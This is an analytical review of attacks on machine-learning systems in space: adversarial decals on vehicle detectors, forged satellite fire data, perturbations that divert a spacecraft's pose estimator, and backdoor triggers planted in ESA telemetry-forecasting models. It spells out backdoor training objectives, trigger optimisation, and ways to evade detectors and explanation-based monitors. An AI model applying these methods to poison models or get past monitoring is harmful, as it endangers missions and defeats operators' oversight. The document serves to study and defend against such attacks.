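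In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a 2 m decal on a vehicle's roof, using only colours that their printer could reproduce. Their main target was a model that labels which pixels belong to vehicles. The decal succeeded in 28.9% of cases when the camera was within 10° of vertical and in none when it was more than 60° from vertical. For views close to vertical, the success rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m.

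Much of this fall is due to resolution. As a camera moves away, each pixel covers more ground and averages out more of the pattern's detail. At Sentinel-2's 20 m resolution, the entire decal would fill a hundredth of a pixel. A pattern can therefore fool a satellite only if it is enormous, like the one for the cloud detector, or if the satellite has a much sharper camera. Viewing angle is less of an obstacle, because a satellite looking straight down sees the pattern from the angle that suits the attacker best.

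A physical pattern also has to work in many pictures that the attacker cannot see in advance. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack. A pattern made for one particular image, with no limits on colour, removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while a single pattern made for all the training images removed only 6.5%. Demonstrations on individual images can therefore make physical attacks look far stronger than they are.

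The team printed the decal and photographed it on two model vehicles at scaled distances. The target this time was a detector that draws boxes around vehicles, a type that the decals had rarely fooled even in simulation. None of the 21 usable tests succeeded, so the true success rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence that the attack fails in reality. Even if the printed decal worked 12.1% of the time, the simulated rate that the team uses for comparison, 21 independent tests would produce no successes about 7% of the time.

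Attackers have done better in full-size tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. In digital tests, the ground pattern cut the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof pattern by 72.6%. In photographs of real cars from about 40 m up, the roof pattern was stronger, cutting confidence by 66–80%, compared with 25–57% for the ground pattern. In their table, Woo and Lee credit these physical results to a 2022 paper by Andrew Du and co-authors, so they are not new measurements. A roof pattern stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas a small error in placing the ground pattern spoils its effect. The cloud pattern would be less sensitive to placement, because its designers optimised it for random positions.

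Bad weather seems to weaken such attacks only slightly. When Woo and Lee added simulated fog, rain, snow and brightness changes, the ground pattern still cut confidence by 78.0%. The weather did more harm to the detector itself, lowering its accuracy score without any pattern from 56% to 34%. Woo and Lee conclude that attackers gain nothing by including weather when they optimise a pattern, but their results are mixed. Patterns optimised with weather reduced confidence less but left the detector with a lower accuracy score for all three placements they tried.

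### Forged fires in NASA's data

An attacker who can replace the satellite data does not have to account for paint, distance or weather. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) examines this kind of attack on Terra and Aqua, two NASA satellites launched in 1999 and 2002. Their instruments measure infrared light, and NASA's FIRMS service uses the measurements to map active fires for users in more than 160 countries. The satellites transmit without encryption so that scientists anywhere can receive the data, and the radio link has no other way to authenticate the sender.

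In an overshadowing attack, someone near a ground station transmits a stronger signal than the satellite's, and the receiver decodes the false one. The attacker does not need access to the satellite. Salkield and colleagues tested how false data would affect NASA's processing software by running it in a laboratory on archived 2015 measurements of California with altered infrared values. The software reported fires where there were none and, in another test, missed real ones. Malformed data also crashed it.

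The researchers did not transmit anything to a real ground station, so the radio part of the attack remains unproven. They estimate that the equipment would cost less than $1,000. *Satellite Spoofing from A to Z*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, more cautiously concludes that cheap hardware can effectively forge navigation signals, but that this does not generalise well to other satellite systems.

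Salkield and colleagues describe the fire-detection algorithm as a series of checks, so it does not appear to be a learned model. A fire must be hotter than its surroundings and must not be located in water, and the software must distinguish smoke from cloud. These checks made false fires harder to create because the attacker had to choose plausible places for them. They did not prevent an attacker from hiding a fire, which only required levelling the peaks in the infrared values.

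*Firefly* is therefore evidence of a weakness in unauthenticated data, and any model that uses such data has the same weakness. Replacing the checks with a neural network would not help, because a convincing forged fire should look like a fire to a good model. It could make matters worse, because an attacker who can set the pixel values directly, through a forged signal or malicious flight software, can use the fast gradient sign method against the network without having to paint or print a pattern on the ground. Changes too small for an analyst to notice might then hide a fire, provided the attacker knows the model or has a good surrogate.

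### Authentication and comparison

The main defence against forgery is cryptographic authentication. The satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code from each block of data, and the receiver rejects any block whose code is wrong. Salkield and colleagues attribute the lack of cryptography on newer satellites, such as JPSS-2, launched in 2022, partly to the power and cost of high-speed cryptographic hardware. Open-access data can also be authenticated. With a digital signature, anyone can read the data and check its origin, but only the holder of the secret key can sign it. Operators also have to protect their keys, and those for one South Korean weather satellite's encrypted data appeared on the Korea Meteorological Administration's website.

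Older satellites often cannot be upgraded, but their ground stations can. Salkield and colleagues suggest three checks:

- Stations can compare what they received from the same satellite. An attacker would then have to deceive several of them at once.
- Precise timing can show whether a signal came from the satellite's predicted position in orbit.
- A receiver can learn the small imperfections that identify a particular transmitter. Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Watch This Space*, developed this method, called fingerprinting, with older satellites in mind.

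Comparing data between stations is probably the easiest measure to introduce for Terra and Aqua, since many stations already receive data from these satellites. Fingerprinting is more demanding, and if it relies on a learned model, attackers may be able to evade that model too.

Authentication proves where data came from, but not that they are true. A picture of the painted pattern would carry a valid signature, and so would false readings from malicious software on the satellite. *Silent Subversion* (2026) demonstrates that such readings look normal to operators. Detecting either kind of false input requires a comparison with something the attacker does not control. For fires, this could be another satellite that passes over the same area, although fires can start or die down between passes, so one disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. For the cloud detector, operators can use the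 SpIRIT team's method of checking scores against weather data. Because a painted pattern stays in place while clouds move, they can look for sites that the filter rejects on repeated passes under clear skies.

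## Camera navigation at rendezvous: using explanations to detect tampered images

A spacecraft that inspects, refuels or repairs another has to fly very close to it. To steer safely, the approaching spacecraft, or chaser, must know the target's pose, its position and orientation relative to the chaser. Some targets carry markers or a radio link that make their pose easy to determine. For others, the chaser has to work it out from its own sensors. Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, note that many recent studies use a single camera because it is cheaper, lighter and needs less power than the alternatives.

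Some pose networks find known points on the target, such as corners and antenna tips, and a separate program calculates the pose from where those points appear in the image. Others estimate the pose directly from the image. Developers train both kinds mainly on rendered images, since they usually have a computer model of the target but few photographs of it in orbit. Networks trained this way can be accurate. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) reports average orientation errors of 1.17° and 1.56° on two sets of laboratory photographs, after training only on synthetic images.

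An error of 2 m can cause a collision when the target is 3 m away, but it hardly matters at 60 m, because the chaser can correct it with later images. In 2005 NASA's DART (a rendezvous experiment, not the later asteroid mission of the same name) hit the satellite it was meant to approach. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s while its navigation software put it 130 m away and retreating. A satellite-navigation receiver gave velocities that were off by about 0.6 m/s, and badly designed software made the error worse; no attacker was involved. DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same wrong position and speed.

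### A simulated approach to Jason-1

Nabil Aouf's group at City St George's, University of London, worked with ESA to test whether an attacker could cause such errors in a learned pose estimator and whether a second model could detect the attack. In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) simulated a chaser approaching the satellite Jason-1 from 60 m to 10 m. They rendered 13 approaches of 2,500 images each and used 80% of the 32,500 images for training.

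Their pose network passes each image through a stack of convolutional layers, then averages each of the resulting 1,000 feature maps into a single number. Two output layers convert these averages into three numbers for position and six for orientation. The network uses six numbers for orientation because a three-number description jumps abruptly at some angles, which makes it hard to learn. On the test images, the average error was 0.49 m in position and 0.68° in orientation. These figures are probably optimistic because the team divided individual images, rather than whole approaches, between the training and test sets. Successive images are only about 2 cm apart along the path, so many test images must be nearly identical to training images.

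The team attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method, where ε is again the size of the change to each pixel value. They attacked 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, starting at one of six distances, while a simple guidance program used the network's estimates to steer the chaser. An attack succeeded if the chaser missed its stopping point by more than 1 m. Longer attacks and attacks closer to the target generally did more damage. At ε = 0.5, attacking five frames was enough if the attack began at 10 m.

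The simulated guidance program accepts each new pose estimate without checking it. Spacecraft navigation software normally compares measurements with its own predictions, so a few bad frames should have less effect on a real chaser. The attack also requires the pose network's weights and a way to alter images between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access might be able to change the pose estimate directly or switch off the detector. A detector is therefore most useful against an attacker who can reach the camera data but not the navigation computer.

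### Shapley values

The detector relies on Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. In machine learning, the players are the model's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output over a set of background examples.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a satellite from two features, the satellite's apparent size and the position of its antenna. The average estimate over the background images is 40 m. For a new image, the apparent size alone would change the estimate to 30 m, the antenna alone would change it to 36 m, and both together change it to 20 m. Shapley values divide this 20 m drop between the two features. If size is counted first, it contributes −10 m (from 40 to 30). If it is counted after the antenna, it contributes −16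 m (from 36 to 20). Its Shapley value is the average, −13 m. The antenna contributes −4 m if counted first and −10 m if counted second, so its Shapley value is −7 m. The Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is −20 m here.

With n features, the same averaging over every possible order gives

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is each set of features without feature i, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest vary as they do in the background examples. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so programs have to approximate. Wang and colleagues use DeepSHAP, which replaces the non-linear steps of a network with linear approximations. Their background examples are 1,000 training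 images.

### Turning explanations into a detector

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a reason to expect Shapley values to reveal an attack. A small change to an image has little effect on sturdy features, such as a car's wheels, so it has to work through fragile ones that a person would not notice. An attacked image should then show an unusual pattern of Shapley values even if it looks normal. They computed these values near the end of two image classifiers and trained a detector on them. The detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 and did about as well on kinds of attack left out of its training. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports about 99% accuracy for a similar method on everyday photographs.

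Wang and colleagues applied the idea to pose estimation. A full image contains 1,071,360 pixel values, too many to explain one by one, so they computed Shapley values for the 1,000 pooled features. Each of the nine outputs has its own 1,000 Shapley values, for a total of 9,000 per image. An LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, processes them one output at a time, and further layers classify the image as clean or attacked. The team trained this detector on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked images.

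Publicity for the project describes a different detector from the published design. According to Quadir, in *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, and the project's page on ResearchPlus, the LSTM looks for inconsistencies over time. In the published design, its sequence consists of the nine outputs for a single image, so it can't detect that the target seems to have jumped several metres between two frames. Such a jump would be a valuable clue, and detecting it requires no explanation of the network.

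The Shapley values here cannot show which parts of the image the network uses, although ResearchPlus also describes them as doing so, because the pooling step averages over the whole image before they are calculated. An engineer would see that feature 417, say, had an unusually large effect on the estimated distance, but not where in the image it came from. The detector that uses these values is itself an opaque model.

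It is not even clear that the explanations contribute anything. As published, a single layer separates the pooled features from each output. If that layer is linear, as output layers for this kind of task usually are, it multiplies each feature h<sub>i</sub> by a fixed weight w<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results. The Shapley value then reduces to

φ<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> (h<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>)

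where m<sub>i</sub> is the feature's average over the background images. All 9,000 values would be rescaled copies of the same 1,000 features, and a detector could read those features directly. Wang and colleagues did not test this simpler detector. The comparison matters, because the 1,000 features cost nothing extra to compute.

### Results in simulation and in the laboratory

For a test with real photographs, the team built a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved a camera towards it while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The team took three sets of 750 images, at scaled distances equivalent to between about 51 m and 17 m, and replaced the background with black. They had retrained both networks on rendered images of the scale model. The position error rose to about 1.43 m, according to ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC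 Systems* (2024), a summary of the whole project.

The table combines the detector's accuracy with the results of the guidance test, in which the team tried 24 combinations of distance and duration at each strength.

| Attack strength ε | Simulated approaches that missed | Detector accuracy in simulation | Detector accuracy in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 of 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13 of 24 | 99.99% | 100% |
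| 0.1 | 2 of 24 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10 of 24 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 0 of 24 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The publicized averages of 99.2% and 96.3% cover only the three weakest attacks. The averages over all five would be 99.5% and 97.8%, so the publicized figures slightly understate the result.

In simulation, the detector makes most of its errors on attacks too weak to divert the chaser, which is reassuring. The laboratory results are less reassuring, because weak attacks distorted the position estimates more on real photographs than on rendered ones. The strongest attacks are not very realistic, since at ε = 0.5 every pixel value moves by half the full brightness range, which anyone looking at the picture would notice. Oddly, the attack at ε = 0.1 caused only a fifth as many misses as a weaker one. The team seems to have run each combination once, so chance may explain the difference.

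When the team used a projector to cast the calculated pattern onto the physical model, the detector's average detection rate fell further, to 80%. In its summary, ESA suggests lighting and the camera's own image processing as possible causes. The result shows how quickly performance can drop when an attack differs from the training examples, although it seems unlikely that someone would project patterns onto a satellite in orbit.

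### What 96.3% means when attacks are rare

Wang and colleagues count the detector as correct on a frame if it flags an attacked image or passes a clean one. They don't report how often it flags clean images, and nearly all images on a real approach would be clean. In their tests, about 55–60% of the simulated frames and about 70% of the laboratory frames were under attack, because an attack began with a probability of 0.2 at each frame and then continued for several more.

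Suppose a chaser takes 10,000 images during an approach, one per second for nearly three hours, and an attacker alters 20 of them. If the detector is right 96.3% of the time on both altered and unaltered images, it catches 19 of the 20 altered ones. It also raises false alarms on 3.7% of the unaltered images, which is 369 false alarms, or about one every 27 seconds. Only about 5% of its alarms are genuine. The detector is also less accurate overall than one that never raises an alarm, which would be right on 99.8% of the images.

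The true false-alarm rate was probably much lower than 3.7%, at least in the laboratory. The detector made no errors there with the three strongest attacks, so it flagged no clean images in those runs. Clean images are no harder to classify when the attack is weaker, so nearly all the errors at ε = 0.01 must have been missed attacks. That would mean the detector missed about 13% of the attacked images at that strength.

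Those perfect runs would have covered about 1,400 different clean images if each used all 2,250 photographs. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would have about a 6% chance of getting through that many without an error, so a rate that high is unlikely but possible. On a long approach, it would still matter:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms in 9,980 clean images | Share of alarms that are genuine |
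|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 369 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 95% |

Operators could require three alarms in a row before the chaser reacts. If errors were independent, even a 3.7% error rate would produce a false response on only about 39% of such approaches, and an attack lasting 20 frames would almost certainly trigger a response. But errors in neighbouring images are unlikely to be independent, because a solar panel reflection that confuses the detector in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

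Unfamiliar conditions can also make attacks harder to detect. ESA's project also tested two versions of the detector in a simulated Mars landing. They were 96% and 98% accurate when an attack continued until touchdown. In a second test, the attack stopped after 30 steps, leaving the lander in states it had never encountered in training. Accuracy fell to 90% and 93% because the detectors now had to distinguish attacks from unfamiliar situations.

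### Attackers who know about the detector

The results so far apply to an attacker who ignores the detector. Wang and colleagues used a single attack method, at the same five strengths, to both train and test their detector. Fidel and colleagues tried many methods but left attacks designed to evade their detector to future work. They expected such attacks to be difficult because Shapley values are not differentiable, so an attacker could not simply follow a gradient. That protection would disappear if the pose network's output layer is linear, because the formula for its Shapley values is then easy to differentiate.

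*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) tested a related design, a detector built on an interpretable image classifier. The detector held up against attackers who knew only the general strategy. Attackers with full access failed with the fast gradient sign method but succeeded with a stronger method, which uses optimisation to search for the best change. Success against the fast gradient sign method, the only attack used on the Jason-1 detector, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure. *Resilient machine learning in space systems*, a separate study of attacks on spacecraft pose estimation, also reports that an optimisation-based attack performed well.

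Attackers can target the explanation too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises proofs and experiments showing that a tiny change to an input can drastically alter the explanation while barely changing the model's output. *eXIAA* (2025) did this to several explanation methods, including one related to the method used for Jason-1, and usually changed the classifier's confidence by less than 5%. On a chaser, such an attack could set off the detector while the pose estimate is still correct, and a series of these false alarms might be enough to stop a repair mission.

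The opposite attack is more dangerous because it makes the output wrong while keeping the explanation normal. A different research group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), demonstrated this in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* on models that classify sequences of measurements such as heart recordings. With full access to the classifier and the program that explains it, they forced a wrong answer of their choice while the explanation still highlighted a plausible part of the signal. Nobody appears to have tried this on a spacecraft pose network, and it might be harder there. If it worked, a person who checked the explanation before trusting the output would be more confident in the wrong answer than someone who saw no explanation.

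The experiments support the claim that numbers from inside a pose network can be used to detect one known type of attack, provided the attacker doesn't try to hide it. This is narrower than the suggestion in Quadir's article that operators could stop attacks by examining the AI's reasoning.

### After an alarm

An alarm does not give the chaser a correct pose. Ziwei Wang, the study's lead author, told Quadir that the main aim is to reduce the effect of attacks on the spacecraft and that detection is only part of this. According to ESA's summary, the project did not thoroughly examine what should happen after detection.

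The chaser could hold its position or back away, but it needs a reliable position estimate to do either safely. DART's collision-avoidance system failed because it lacked one. The Jason-1 detector similarly depends on the same camera and network as the pose estimate. A lidar or a second camera with separate electronics would be a better basis for a retreat and would provide an independent check on the pose, but it would add the mass and cost that a single camera is meant to avoid.

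### Explanations as a debugging tool

Computing power also limits what a chaser can do on board. Church and Nikolian ran their pose network on a small graphics computer from a family that has flown in orbit. One pass took 133.8 milliseconds, and the board drew 32 W, nearly 18 times as much as the chip that ran CloudScout. Their best accuracy required running three networks on four rotated copies of each image. Those twelve passes would take about 1.6 seconds if run one after another. Producing an explanation would require further computation. Wang and colleagues say explaining only the pooled features could make their method fast enough for real use, but they give no timings.

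None of this matters much on the ground, where engineers have time to check an explanation against other evidence. Legrand and colleagues developed a method for finding which features of a satellite a pose network relies on. They freeze the pose network and train a second model to draw the satellite from any given viewpoint. During this step, the second model learns only from the pose network's errors, not from photographs, so it learns to draw the features the network uses to recover the correct pose. This takes about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

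For one well-known pose network, the pictures showed mainly the satellite's edges and antennas, which are sensible features to rely on. Legrand and colleagues then trained a version without one of the network's two tasks, locating known points on the satellite. The pictures for this version lacked the thin side antennas and contained traces of the solar-panel texture from the synthetic training images, which suggested that the network had learned details of the rendering. Consistent with this, its average orientation error on laboratory photographs taken under a bright lamp that imitates the Sun was 34.9°, compared with 15.5° for the original. Engineers could have found the larger error with an ordinary accuracy test, but the pictures also indicated a likely cause.

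## Poisoned training data: hidden triggers in telemetry-forecasting models

The pose network learned details of its synthetic training images by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately teach a model a pattern by putting it into the training data. In 2025 ESA ran a public competition to test how well people could recover such patterns from models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. The best teams recovered most of them accurately, though the organisers had given them information that an operator checking a suspect model would not have.

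### From forecast to alarm

If y is a measured telemetry value, ŷ the forecast for the same moment and τ a threshold, the monitoring software raises an alarm when

|y − ŷ| > τ

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, combined such forecasts with a threshold that adapts to the model's errors. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze (2026) compared forecasting with two kinds of classifier on an ESA dataset. Forecasting did best, scoring 92.7% on a measure that penalises false alarms more than missed faults. A much smaller version scored 88.8% and needed only 59 KB of memory, so such monitors could run on board as well as on the ground.

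In an invented example, a healthy voltage is 28.0 V, a fault lowers it to 26.5 V, and an alarm sounds when the measured voltage differs from the model's prediction by more than 1.0 V. A model trained on clean data predicts 28.0 V, so the fault produces a gap of 1.5 V and triggers the alarm. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model predicts 26.8 V whenever a certain pattern appears in the preceding telemetry. If the fault follows that pattern, the gap is only 0.3 V and no alarm sounds. If the pattern appears while the voltage is healthy, the gap is 1.2 V and the operators get a false alarm.

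A fixed lower limit of 27.0 V would catch this fault whatever the model predicts, which is a good reason to keep the old limit checks running alongside a learned monitor.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. In a telemetry monitor, however, the damage can be easy to misread. If the software sets its alarm threshold from the model's typical errors, a worse model gets a higher threshold, so the monitor raises few alarms and misses faults.

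Clean-label poisoning uses harmful examples whose labels are correct. An attacker might add a small patch to pictures that are correctly labelled cloudy, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. If the cloud is hard to recognise in those pictures, the network may learn to rely on the patch, and the attacker can later add the patch to a clear scene to make the network classify it as cloudy. In forecasting, nobody assigns labels, because the correct answer is the next stretch of telemetry. An attacker who could influence a spacecraft's schedule might therefore poison a model with truthful records. If a harmless heater cycle always came shortly before a real but harmless voltage dip, the model would learn to expect a dip after that cycle. A heater cycle just before a fault could then hide the fault.

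A backdoor requires the model to learn two things at once. In the earlier notation, with T for the trigger and y<sub>j</sub>* for the answer the attacker wants, the training minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(f(x<sub>i</sub>, w), y<sub>i</sub>) + λ · (1/m) · Σ L(f(x<sub>j</sub> + T, w), y<sub>j</sub>*)

The first part is the ordinary loss on n clean examples, which keeps normal accuracy high. The second part plants the backdoor through m poisoned examples. The two rarely conflict, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary data. The constant λ sets the balance between them. If it is too small, the model never learns the trigger, and if it is too large, the model's ordinary forecasts suffer and somebody may notice. An attacker who can only supply data cannot set this loss directly, but mixing m poisoned examples into n clean ones has the same effect, with λ = m/n.

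The attacker can also optimise the trigger itself. *BACKTIME* (2024) treats this as two nested problems, in which a surrogate model learns from the poisoned data and a second network adjusts the triggers to make the attack stronger and harder to see. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this and similar attacks with triggers at 3% of the time steps in 30% of the channels (the separate measurements in the telemetry). According to SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, tainted examples are easy to slip into datasets with thousands or millions of entries.

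### ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt

The competition ran on the data-science contest site Kaggle from 29 May to 29 August 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe its design and results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. They chose the problem because operators must retrain telemetry models regularly as a mission changes, and each update gives an attacker another chance to attack. ESA's catalogue of AI security risks in space also lists data poisoning and backdoors among the nine most common threats.

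The data came from a real ESA mission. The organisers took three related channels covering 14 years and averaged them over ten-minute intervals. They trained a clean version of N-HiTS, a forecasting network that ESA's operations centre is considering for operational use. Their version has about 12.7 million weights and uses 400 time steps, nearly three days of telemetry, to forecast the next 400.

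The organisers made 45 other models from this clean one by training it further on altered data. Each trigger was 75 time steps (12.5 hours) long, and they added it to the normal signal in one, two or all three channels. The shapes included sine waves, square waves, a constant shift, a short burst of oscillation that grows and fades, and a random zigzag. One of the 45 "triggers" was zero throughout, so that model had no backdoor.

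The organisers trained the other 44 models to repeat the trigger in their forecasts. If f<sub>c</sub> is the clean model, f<sub>p</sub> the poisoned one and X the recent telemetry, then

f<sub>p</sub>(X) ≈ f<sub>c</sub>(X)

f<sub>p</sub>(X + T) ≈ f<sub>c</sub>(X) + T

A poisoned model can hide a fault simply by copying the trigger into its forecast. In the voltage example, suppose the trigger is a 0.8 V dip, which is too small to set off the alarm but makes the model forecast a second dip, to 27.2 V. If the fault occurs at the time of the forecast dip, the measured voltage differs from the forecast by only 0.7 V, so there is no alarm. Kotowski and colleagues worry more about false forecasts. An attacker who knows what a certain event looks like in the telemetry could make the model predict it repeatedly. In the worst case, this could send the spacecraft into safe mode, a protective state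 with most functions switched off, again and again. The competition did not measure either effect, only whether teams could recover the triggers.

To plant each trigger, the organisers took the last tenth of the record and split it into three equal parts. They left one part clean, added copies of the trigger to another at regular intervals, and trained the model on both. They used the third part to check that the backdoor worked. The poisoned part was only a thirtieth of the original dataset, as Kotowski and colleagues stress, but it was half of the data in the update, so a real attacker using this method would need access to a large share of the data the operator retrains on. The organisers also kept training until the response was strong enough and discarded triggers that the model did not learn properly, advantages that an attacker who could only tamper with the data would not have.

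### How well the teams recovered the triggers

Teams submitted a reconstruction of all 45 triggers. Each consists of 75 values in three channels, or 225 numbers, and its score was

(1/225) · Σ min(|T<sub>i</sub> − T̂<sub>i</sub>| / R, 1)

where T̂ is the reconstruction and R is the range of the true trigger, counting zero as part of the range. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 1. Teams could see their average score on 15 of the triggers during the competition, and the other 30 decided the ranking.

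| Entry | Score | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.173 | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 min |
| Widely copied public program | 0.098 | 7 h 9 min |
| Shotte (third) | 0.057 | not published |
| ESA Sports (second) | 0.051 | 1 h 2 min |
| AmbrosM (first) | 0.044 | 13 h 7 min |

The scoring scale makes errors look smaller than they are. Most triggers affect a single channel, so an all-zeros submission gets two-thirds of the numbers right and scores 0.173. The winning score, 0.044, is about three-quarters lower. If all the remaining error in a one-channel trigger were in the affected channel, it would be about 13% of the trigger's range there. Only half of the 217 teams beat the all-zeros submission, and about a third beat the baseline, many of them by copying the public program.

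AmbrosM, the entry of Ambros Marzetta from the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, began by trying 35 simple shapes in different combinations of channels. It adjusted the most promising shape in small steps, for example by stretching, shifting or smoothing it, and refined the result with gradient descent. To judge a candidate trigger δ, it measured how much the forecast changes when δ is added to the input:

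G(δ) = f<sub>p</sub>(X + δ) − f<sub>p</sub>(X)

Since the backdoor copies its trigger, G(T) should be close to T. The program therefore searched for a δ that produces a large response closely resembling δ itself. Requiring a large response ruled out δ = 0, which always reproduces itself exactly. The program also repeatedly replaced δ with G(δ), which can converge on the true trigger, but only from a starting point that is already close.

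ESA Sports, a team from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna, started with 100 candidate shapes, generated new ones from the best, and used gradient descent to improve the top candidates. Both teams tested their candidates at several positions in the telemetry, which made the results more accurate. All the top entries also set channels with no clear response to zero.

The random zigzag was meant to be impossible for a person to guess, yet AmbrosM and Shotte reconstructed it almost exactly. ESA Sports blurred it with a smoothing filter. The hardest trigger was a square wave in two channels, for which the best reconstruction scored 0.043. Several reconstructed triggers had the right shape in the wrong place, because the poisoned models also responded to copies shifted slightly in time. This helps attackers, because their pattern doesn't have to be exact, and it leaves investigators with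 several plausible answers.

### What the teams knew in advance

The competition tested whether participants could recover a trigger that they had good reason to believe existed. They knew that it was 75 steps long, that each model had at most one, and that the model would copy it. They also had the clean model and clean data for comparison. The winning method depends on these facts, since G(T) ≈ T holds only for a backdoor that repeats its trigger. If the trigger were a heater cycle that made the model predict a voltage dip, replacing each guess with the model's response would not recover the heater cycle.

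An operator would first have to decide whether the model contains a backdoor. The competition provides little evidence of how reliably the teams' methods can do this, because only one of the 45 models was clean. All three leading teams correctly submitted zeros for it, but ESA Sports did so by hand after its program failed to converge on an answer. A correct result on a single clean model is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 95%. A useful follow-up would include dozens of clean models, each updated on different data.

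Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is narrow, with fixed trigger lengths and simple shapes, and doubt that the winning methods would scale to unknown lengths and delays. The methods need little computing time per model, about 17 minutes for AmbrosM and under two minutes for ESA Sports, so an operator could run a much wider search before each update. Knowing what to search for is harder. More capable attacks already exist. *BadTime* (2025) manipulates forecasts up to 720 steps ahead, compared with 12 for earlier forecasting backdoors such as *BACKTIME*.

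Reconstructing a suspected trigger lets an engineer compare it with the mission's records, which a simple verdict of "poisoned" would not. This comparison is useful because a suspicious pattern may be innocent. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new sequence of telecommands followed by the spacecraft's genuine response.

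### Defences without advance knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues tested 13 existing defences under harder conditions, in which the defender knows neither the trigger nor which data the attacker poisoned. Their data describe traffic, weather and electrical transformers, so the results may not apply to spacecraft. They scored the defences used during training on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. On the traffic data, methods that filter out suspicious examples scored at most about 0.54, and the one that tries to reconstruct the trigger scored about 0.51. These scores are probably low because the attacker alters only some channels. When a method examines all channels together, the clean ones dilute the signal, which may be why the teams in ESA's competition gained so much from picking out the affected channels.

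Checks on the finished model during operation did little better than guessing, and the best had an average AUC of 0.551. This poor detection is a bigger problem than the slowness that Nguyen and colleagues also criticize. One check took 278 seconds for 200 forecasts that normally take 2.5 seconds, but 1.4 seconds per forecast is fast enough on a ground computer when telemetry arrives every ten minutes.

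Further training on data known to be clean helped somewhat, with scores around 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues' method, TimeGuard, needs no such data. It identifies likely clean examples separately for each channel and time by checking for two signs of poisoning. The first is that a model trained to predict the past from the future tends to do badly on poisoned stretches, because a planted pattern makes the future depend on the past but not the reverse. The second is that poisoned stretches resemble one another unusually closely. TimeGuard starts with the examples that show neither sign and gradually admits more.

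On the traffic data, it scored between 0.81 and 0.87 and increased forecasting errors on clean inputs by less than 5%, but training took about 58% longer. On the transformer data, its score against *BACKTIME* was only 0.65, and errors on clean inputs rose by 14%. The second clue could work less well on spacecraft telemetry, because a satellite repeats much the same cycle on every orbit and its normal readings also resemble one another closely. The scores are also limited because they are higher when forecasts stay far from the attacker's target, whether or not those forecasts are correct.

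### Models that keep learning after launch

Several satellites have already trained models in orbit. Besides OPS-SAT, Lupu and colleagues mention D-Orbit's ION Satellite Carrier, which trained models for cloud detection and disaster response on a small Intel chip. These demonstrations of learning involved no attacker. But training on ten uploaded labels improved SpIRIT's cloud detector and changed most of its outputs, so ten false labels might do a similar amount of harm.

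On the ground, operators can retrain far more often. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that trains each month on the previous month's telemetry. It needs no labels and works from the second month of a mission. It looks for readings that the model reconstructs poorly or that lie far from the usual groups, rather than forecasting them. Like forecasting-based monitors, it raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold.

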